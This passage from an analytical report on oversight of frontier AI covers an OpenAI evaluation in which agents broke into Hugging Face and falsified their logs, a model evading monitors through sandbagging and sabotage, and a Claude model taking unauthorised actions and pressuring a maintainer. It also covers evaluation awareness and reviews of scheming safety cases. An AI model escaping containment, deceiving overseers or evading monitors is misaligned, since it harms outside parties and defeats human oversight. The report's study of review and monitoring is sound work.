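OpenAI already had protections that might have prevented the break-in, but it had applied them only to its products. When it later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the models' tendency to attack the surrounding systems fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also had monitors that scanned models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used them on many training runs and most of its staff's coding agents, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors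 would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had used the incident to improve the monitors.

There was a good reason to remove some protections. OpenAI needed to know how well the model could hack in order to choose safeguards for release, and testers learn little about that from a model that refuses to try. But testers can switch off refusals without switching off monitoring.

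A reviewer could also have questioned the test itself. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some tasks may have had no known solution. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Even without predicting how the agents would escape, a reviewer could have asked what a very persistent model might do with a task it could not solve.

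### New conditions for training and internal use

OpenAI locked away the model and paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including part of the training for GPT-6 Astra. It held back its largest planned run of reward-based training for longer. On 26 August the company said this run was still on hold, and on 28 August it restarted a large run, apparently the same one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says new safety and security requirements were in place by then. OpenAI did not say who approved the restart or what results they relied on.

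The new rules clarify when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If OpenAI had classed the June alert at that level, the on-call staff would have needed to establish that it was false to let the evaluation continue. OpenAI also requires monitoring of the model's reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation.

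OpenAI also made internal use of GPT-6 Astra conditional on the results of its alignment tests. This would not have been enough to prevent the Hugging Face incident, because the first message from one agent to others appeared during training, on 12 May, and the break-in happened during an evaluation. A developer cannot test a model without running it, so the earliest tests have to depend on isolation and monitoring.

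Anthropic also reviews models before internal deployment, but critics question how firmly it has committed itself. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists complaints by Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies on safety, including that Anthropic's newer compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment and that the company abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both decisions as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility may be sensible when the right safeguards change every few months, but it also means a developer can more easily approve a model it would once have stopped.

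### GPT-6 Astra's release in stages

OpenAI rates a model Critical for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold after experts tested it on a hardened browser and operating system.

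OpenAI then released Astra in stages. A limited set of organisations got it on 3 September, and paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Only a small group of testers got the strongest hacking abilities, which OpenAI planned to extend to more people who defend computer systems. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* says the general version will review and repair code but refuses to write demonstration attacks.

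A few days of use by selected customers can expose common faults but not rare ones. If Astra did something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks, those customers would have to run about 30,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing it. The limits on hacking abilities probably protect people more than the short delay does, because the limits remain in place after general release.

These limits can fail too. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking, it refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5% of attempts on Astra got past this layer of protection, though OpenAI has others behind it.

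Astra is also harder to monitor than its predecessor. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. In a simulation of more than 54,000 ordinary coding tasks, however, the monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol. The simplest explanation is that Astra behaves better, but fewer flags are weaker evidence of this when the model is better at avoiding them. OpenAI's new rules for training and internal use depend heavily on these monitors.

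### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic argued that, as of 15 July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Anthropic had called this risk "very low" in its previous report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

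The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". A year earlier, for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had also received written answers and interviewed staff. Anthropic could have vetoed the 2026 review or removed any part of it, but removed nothing. METR changed some wording after Anthropic commented but kept its conclusions.

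The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

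An approval based on a model's limited capability needs renewing whenever capability rises, and Anthropic is working to make its models more capable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers cannot rule out a 20% chance that a model is badly misaligned or a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it. If the chance that the model is capable of causing a catastrophe is only 1%, the overall risk is 0.1% (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.01). If that chance is 30% for the next model, the risk rises to 3%, even though its alignment and safeguards are as good as before.

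METR had reached a similar verdict on another part of Anthropic's previous report, which covered the risk of AI automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed in May that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but only because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. For example, it found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

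### A review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Six outside reviewers took a more formal approach to Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind had published a safety case arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The argument had two parts:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and situational awareness, meaning an understanding of its own circumstances.
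2. Tests showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

If both parts of the safety case are true, its conclusion follows. The reviewers took most of their method from older safety-critical industries. They checked the definitions, looked for other ways harm could occur, and tried to argue for the opposite conclusion. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that each reviewer spent about a day a week on this for three months. They had little contact with Google DeepMind apart from a clarification at the start and comments on a draft near the end.

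They found that Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they had to choose their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. The safety case covered "internal deployment", but they could not tell whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also could not tell whether anyone had used the safety case to decide on deployment or whether it was only a research exercise.

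The reviewers' most important criticism concerned the first part of the argument. Google DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from doing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do it. The reviewers found little evidence for this and offered two counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone. In 2012 faulty trading software cost the US firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

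The Knight Capital loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Both it and the CrowdStrike case were accidents, so neither shows that a saboteur would have escaped notice. But the CrowdStrike case shows that one bad change can do enormous damage if ordinary checks miss it. A model trusted to make such changes might need to deceive its overseers only once, so there is good reason to doubt that it would need the stealth of a top expert.

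The reviewers also asked how long the conclusion would remain valid. Situational awareness makes a model more useful, so developers have commercial reasons to increase it. METR's agreement with Anthropic has the same weakness. The reviewers wanted the safety case to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside reviewers often depend on employees to tell them where to look. OpenAI said on 9 October 2026 that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* had reported their departure on 1 October.

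According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not describe the violations.

The researchers dispute this account. Korbak said the company told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI models easy to monitor. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes that OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The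 three also warned in the letter that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

An employee can break a confidentiality rule while giving an evaluator information it needs, but the public evidence does not show whether that happened here. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, other employees may now hesitate before answering METR's questions. OpenAI could reduce that hesitation by agreeing in writing with evaluators beforehand on what staff may share, and by promising not to punish anyone who follows the agreement.

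Candour also depends on what evaluators are allowed to ask about. OpenAI limited the investigation of the Hugging Face incident by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to events between 7 and 13 July. Their 91-page report could cover the break-in, but the missed warnings of May and June and the decision to resume testing mostly fell outside those dates. OpenAI described the warnings in its own reports, but outsiders could not independently judge why staff had let the tests continue.

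### Can the US government stop a launch?

A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, so the government has no formal power under the framework to block a release.

In practice, the US government can stop or reverse at least some launches without calling its decision a licence. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

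It is hard to judge how well this arrangement works, because outsiders cannot check what the government's testers see or what would lead them to object. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that officials would not disclose details. Access before release also would not have covered the model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI did not plan to release it.

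Congress could give the government clearer power to block the development or deployment of an AI system. But according to Mowshowitz, one of Calvin's complaints is that a draft bill from Anthropic would set an "enormously high bar" for doing so. Amodei replied that the company could have handled the bill better.

### Secrecy, speed and expertise

The best argument for outside review is that it has found things developers missed. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had entered other organisations' real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August the company found a fourth incident, from January, while assembling records to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. METR had not started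 reading when Anthropic found the fourth incident, so having to share the evidence was useful in itself.

Outside reviewers can also correct the emphasis of a public statement. Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of its report, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

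The public cannot check most of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The concern is legitimate because publishing a way to speed up AI research could increase the risk under review. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected its findings. Readers therefore know that important evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

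That trust depends on METR's independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. These ties do not show that METR's judgements are wrong, and it has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's evidence. Still, an accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

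Even good reviewers can take too long. Jurkovic and colleagues published their review on 20 October, 14 weeks after the date covered by Anthropic's claim. They agreed with the claim mainly because of limited model capability, so their review may be weak evidence about a stronger model released in the meantime. The DeepMind review took about 78 person-days over three months. Six people working full-time could have done it in under three weeks, which would fit within the US government's 30 days if the developer had its evidence ready.

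The two reviews also required different expertise. The DeepMind reviewers could find an undefined term or a weak premise by reading a public document, while METR needed withheld examples to judge Anthropic's monitoring. A developer could use both, with safety engineers first checking the argument and evaluators with inside access then checking whether the evidence for it is true.

Outside testers can also cause the harm they are looking for. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5, the company's own model, took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 test runs by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off, and the institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time but has since changed. Tests by outside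 experts evidently need the same isolation and monitoring as tests by a developer's own staff.

春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that on 15 October Anthropic announced it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team. It also gave them computers and office space, and it cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Amodei had compared such embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. But unlike bank supervisors, METR has no legal powers and can only report what it finds. Anthropic could narrow this gap by promising to pause internal use of a model whenever METR reports a serious unresolved risk, and to publish its reasons before resuming.

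## What the cases share, where they differ, and what follows for frontier releases

Like the Zurich ethics committee, METR can advise but not stop anything. Other reviews failed at different steps, and a few held:

| Case | Step that failed or held | What reviewers knew | Who exposed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adhesiabloc, the invented gel | Examination failed at one board and held at two | A false claim of FDA clearance, with no animal data | GAO's undercover investigators |
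| Zurich's Reddit experiment | Decision: the committee could only advise | The problems with consent and the forum's rules | The researchers and the forum's moderators |
| JPMorgan's risk model | Decision failed | Manual spreadsheets, doubtful data, thin testing | Journalists |
| Meta's chatbot rules | Approval failed | The text of the rules, if they read it | A journalist |
| Epic's sepsis alert | Examination: hospitals often skipped local tests | Epic's own accuracy figures | University researchers |
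| New York hiring tools | Scope: employers judge whether the law covers them | Nothing about tools that employers consider exempt | Academic researchers and the state comptroller |
| US federal AI | Scope: agencies classify their own uses | The agency's description | Journalists and researchers |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | Decision held after a pilot | Results of bias tests | The city's analysts |
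| GPT-4 in India | Microsoft reportedly bypassed the board | Unclear | Journalists |
| Unit 8200's use of Azure | Re-review failed | Storage and services, but not the files' contents | Journalists with leaked documents |
| GPT-4o update | Recognition and decision failed | Good ratings and some testers' unease | Users and OpenAI's monitoring |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Decision held | Bad results on honesty and staying within limits | OpenAI's tests |
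| Hugging Face break-in | Scope: launch review did not cover internal tests | On-call staff saw security alerts | Hugging Face |

Outsiders exposed most of the failures. For example, Hugging Face itself detected and contained the intruding agent, according to IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*.

These cases all became public, so they cannot show how often review works. They also make the role of outsiders look larger than it is, because faults that companies find and fix themselves rarely make the news.

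Even so, reviewers in these cases rarely examined a harmful project and saw nothing wrong. That happened at Coast and perhaps at Meta. The Zurich committee and JPMorgan's reviewers identified serious faults before the projects went ahead, and some of OpenAI's testers sensed that something was off with GPT-4o. Microsoft's test in India and OpenAI's hacking evaluations apparently never came before a board that could have refused them.

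Amsterdam stopped Smart Check and OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra after tests gave decision-makers specific reasons for concern. Both also lost fairly little by stopping, because Amsterdam still had its caseworkers and OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell.

### Five conditions for a catch

A review catches a harmful use only if five things go right. The values below are invented, and each assumes that the earlier conditions hold:

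| Condition | Probability | Chance that everything has gone right so far |
|---|---|---|
| The use is in scope | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| The applicant describes it accurately | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Reviewers recognise the harm | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| The decision-maker acts | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| The approved use remains the actual use | 0.9 | 0.36 |

The chance of catching a harm is the product of the five probabilities, about 36%, even though none of them looks alarming on its own. If better reviewers raised recognition from 0.7 to 0.9, that chance would rise only to 47%, and perfect recognition would raise it to 52%. Raising all five probabilities by 0.05 would bring it to 49%, so small improvements at every step can help slightly more than a large improvement in the reviewers.

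The calculation is simplified in two ways. First, a good reviewer will sometimes discover a harm that the applicant left out, so the true figure is a little higher. Second, the calculation's last condition applies mainly to conditional approvals. After a refusal, the equivalent danger is that the project returns under another name.

None of the organisations in these cases has published figures for all five conditions, but some evidence exists on what developers disclose. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examines model cards, the documents that developers publish alongside their models on Hugging Face. In July 2024, 64,116 of 461,181 cards had a section on risks. About 85% of those sections had no substance, mostly because developers had left the template's default text in place. Only about 2% of all cards therefore contained real information about risk.

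Developers also worried about different harms from those that reached the news. Malicious use made up 4% of the risks on the cards but more than 22% of the harms in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. Developers may take more trouble over an intake form than a model card, because nobody has to approve a model card. Deepfake scams also make good news stories, so the database may overrepresent them. Still, developers will probably say too little about deliberate abuse on a form that asks what might go wrong.

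### Where the comparison with frontier models breaks

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 older safeguards, from football referees to car recalls, and argues that each analogy with frontier AI fails in some respect. It presents the safeguards as principles, not as proof that they will work for AI.

Much of the analogy holds. Scope matters for frontier models as it does for hiring tools. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to the UK's AI Security Institute, the first time it had bypassed the institute. Like an employer in New York, Anthropic decided whether outsiders would examine the product it wanted to use.

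The second condition is much harder to meet. A manager can describe a hiring tool on one page, but nobody can list everything people will do with a general-purpose model. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) argues that developers test mainly with a typical adult in mind. A security researcher may recognise manipulation in a message that a child would take for ordinary conversation. The paper divides life into six stages, and testing 50 tasks in 20 languages at each stage would already mean 6,000 combinations.

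Reviewers of frontier models therefore have to focus on abilities and access, such as whether a model can break into computers or send money without permission. This is cruder than reviewing a specific use, because the same ability may help both a hospital's security team and a criminal. Reviewers also may not know everything a model can do. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that tests before deployment look for failures that someone has anticipated. A sepsis model will still produce a score from 0 to 100 next year, but a user may give a general-purpose model new tools and find it can do something nobody tested.

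A frontier model may also behave differently in a test because, unlike a sepsis model in a silent trial, it can often tell that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) had language models judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Frontier models did much better than chance, and four open-source ones scored between 0.78 and 0.81, where guessing would score 0.5.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on this conflicts. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous tasks, including some in which they controlled robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, compared with 39% of the others. If it suspected a test in half of all test episodes and never in real use, the tests would show an unsafe rate of about 32% when the real rate was 39%.

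But the suspicion may not have caused the caution, because an obviously dangerous task could prompt both. In one episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be the correct response in a test, but decided that the test "probably wants the pour done" and poured. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments with similarly mixed results. In one, adding or removing reasoning about tests changed how often models took covert actions. In another, doing so had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

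Reviewers often can't correct their results for this effect because they don't know its size. Anthropic found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, criticizes the company for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changed those choices. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator of another frontier model declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested.

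The analogy fails most clearly when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o within about a day because it controlled the servers the model ran on. Once weights are public, anyone can keep a copy and try to remove the safeguards, and the developer can't hold users to the approved uses. Reviewers of an open-weight release should therefore assume someone will remove the safeguards.

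### Design choices and their costs

Someone other than the applicant should decide what is in scope. At a frontier developer, this could be a safety officer with a complete list of training runs, tests and internal deployments. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest putting certain actions under a supervisor's control, such as starting a very large training run or letting agents work outside an isolated environment. TheRULE on isolation would not have covered OpenAI's hacking evaluations when they began, because the company meant to keep them isolated. Tests of dangerous abilities should therefore also require the supervisor's approval. These controls would slow research, and a threshold based on computing power will include some harmless large models and miss some dangerous small ones.

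Direct testing of a system makes a review depend less on what the applicant writes. If tests found 80% of harms no matter how the applicant described the use, the second condition would drop out of the calculation, and the chance of catching a harm would be 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 52%, the same as with perfect recognition from descriptions.

Tests take time and can be dangerous. Tests of Claude Mythos 5 by the UK institute AISI affected outsiders. In the most serious case, AISI (2026) reports, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it. The institute says this caused no real-world harm, but the maintainer had not agreed to take part in a test.

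Managers can ignore an objection more easily if nobody has written it down. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each consequential decision to have a record, made beforehand, of who supplied the evidence, who objected and who decided. An independent supervisor would keep the objectors' names confidential to protect junior staff. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in recommending such records.

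Records can also make people defensive. A manager may refuse anything controversial, like a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by turning away the sickest patients. Employees may avoid putting doubts in writing, as Hagan's colleagues at JPMorgan advised him to do. Judging managers by whether they responded to the evidence, as well as by how the project turned out, would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

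Reviewers also need the power to stop a project. In October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues found no frontier developer that had said who outside the company could stop anything. They propose creating this power by contract first and by law later. Reviewers who have the power may still not use it. Switzerland's financial regulator had expressed concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but had not used the strongest one when the bank collapsed in 2023.

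Reviewers with the power to stop projects will sometimes stop harmless ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposals are harmful, and a board stops 90% of these and 5% of the rest. It will stop 18 harmful projects and 49 harmless ones. A frontier developer may fall behind its rivals if it is the only one to accept an outside veto, so Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the veto take effect only once a set number of developers have signed up.

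Staged release limits how many people an undetected fault can hurt, but it makes most customers wait and exposes the first users to faults that later users may be spared. The first users may also be unrepresentative. A month of use by software companies would reveal little about how a model responds to lonely teenagers, so a developer should include in the early groups the kinds of people it worries about, with their consent and closer supervision.

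Re-review triggers for a frontier model could include new tools, access to more sensitive data or a serious incident. These triggers are only useful if reviewers can keep up. If a developer updates a model every six weeks and its only review team needs eight weeks for each version, about two versions will be waiting after a year. Rosenbacke and colleagues call such a backlog "review debt". They want developers to publish how long each generation of models took to build and to check, along with a rule for what reviewers must finish before the next step. A developer could game these figures by counting build time from a late start or by defining the review narrowly.

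An organisation can measure how often its reviewers miss problems by sending them proposals with known flaws, as GAO did with its gel. Such tests are rare in AI. UN India's *AI explained*, which summarises the work of a UN panel, notes that there are more than 40 AI governance frameworks and guidelines but that people seldom test whether they work.

A useful test needs many planted proposals. If reviewers miss the flaws in 6 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for their miss rate runs from 12% to 54%. If they miss 30 of 100, it runs from 21% to 40%. But at 40 hours per review, 100 planted proposals would take 4,000 hours, more than two people's work for a year, and would delay reviews for real applicants. The test also cannot measure how many projects avoid review or change after approval.

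For frontier models, researchers can plant a flaw in the model itself, creating what they call a model organism. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes one that adds a particular kind of label to the code it writes during tests but not in real use. A developer could give evaluators a model like this without telling them what was wrong with it. If they found the flaw, that would be only mildly reassuring, because a deliberately trained flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

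### Prior review, monitoring and liability

Organisations can also monitor AI systems after release, and courts can make them pay for the harm their systems cause. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* treats audits before deployment, monitoring during use and investigation after incidents as parts of the same task. A regulator with a limited budget still has to decide which of these to strengthen first.

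Prior review is most valuable when nobody can undo the harm. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that developers notify the government before frontier training runs and later submit risk assessments. Regulators might eventually have to approve the runs, as they already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. The government would need experts who could judge the evidence, and slow approval could leave very expensive computers idle.

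Supporters of monitoring can reply that some harms appear only in use. Williams and Scurrell give the example of emotional dependence on a chatbot, which builds up over months. They also cite figures that documented AI incidents rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, and that only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after release. The number of documented incidents may have risen partly because more people used AI and more journalists wrote about it.

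*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) seems to offer stronger evidence. It studied 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database and found that organisations' own monitoring had detected 24 of them and outsiders the other 456. Only 0.4% of the incidents showed evidence of a data-protection impact assessment, a prior review that European law requires for high-risk uses of personal data. This could suggest that organisations neither review their systems before deployment nor monitor them afterwards.

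The sample can't support that conclusion, because the database contains only public incidents. If one in 20 internally detected incidents became public, the 24 would represent 480, more than outsiders found. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge this bias. Their keyword search of the reports could also miss impact assessments, because a journalist writing about a faulty chatbot may not mention one even if the company did it.

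Mumtaz and colleagues report that 87.5% of internally detected incidents complied at least partly with the monitoring rule in the EU's AI Act, compared with 5.3% of other incidents. But they judged compliance partly by how the incident was detected, so some of this difference follows from the definition. The sample also starts in 2020, four years before the EU adopted the Act.

Company records show a very different pattern. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people reported 38.3% of incidents, which implies automated monitors found about 62%. Software probably detects a failing cloud service more easily than an unfair hiring decision, so neither figure should be taken as typical of AI in general.

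Larger samples do not solve the problem. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) assembled 9,705 entries from three incident databases, including 7,027 from a monitor of news reports run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) used the same three databases and took 1,143 of its 1,331 incidents involving children from the OECD monitor. Because both studies rely so heavily on one source, they do not independently confirm each other.

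Popchanovska and colleagues used one article per entry and kept incidents that appeared in more than one database. They did not check whether companies carried out the responses they announced. Many of the responses were bans, lawsuits and payments, but journalists can see these more easily than they can see an engineer retraining a model.

None of these samples can show whether prior review or monitoring prevents more harm. Answering that question would require knowing how many similar systems had and had not gone through review, and how many in each group caused harm. A regulator could begin collecting this data by asking about earlier reviews in its incident reports and keeping a register of systems in use.

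Compulsory reporting would help. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the EU's AI Act gives companies between two and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm. California gives frontier developers 15 days, or 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU rule covers actual harm and mostly leaves out near misses. No widely used system collects reports of near misses in AI.

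California's rule covers some deception that has not yet hurt anyone, but not when it occurs in a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could disagree about whether the rule covers the Hugging Face break-in. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that the agents falsified their activity logs, but this happened during tests of hacking ability. A rule that also covered serious near misses would avoid this argument, though regulators would have many more reports to read.

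Legal liability has a different advantage because it can apply to harms that no reviewer predicted. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even sophisticated review before deployment cannot reliably foresee harms that emerge in use. Courts could also hold liable an employer that wrongly declared its hiring tool exempt.

The victim still has to notice the harm and prove what caused it. If only one in 20 wrongly rejected applicants won a claim, damages would have to be 20 times the loss to give the employer the full incentive to prevent it. The EU recognised how hard such claims are to prove when it proposed a directive on AI liability, but it never adopted the directive.

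Very large harms create another difficulty, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer can expect to pay at most $1 billion. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers whether insurers could correct such distortions. They could charge careless developers more, but this would work only up to the amount they insured.

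*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) discusses a proposal that combines liability with checks before deployment. Liability often falls short when harm is hard to detect, and requiring full approval for every system may be too burdensome. The proposal would require certification for high-risk uses, especially in government, and allow lighter measures elsewhere, such as publishing test results. This division seems sensible, as long as someone other than the developer decides which uses are high-risk.

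Prior review and monitoring also each catch harms that the other misses. If review catches 36% of harmful uses and monitoring stops half of the rest before they do serious damage, together they stop 68%. Review alone would stop that many only if each of the five conditions had a probability of about 0.93. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses most of the benefit of monitoring, so it needs much stricter review before release.
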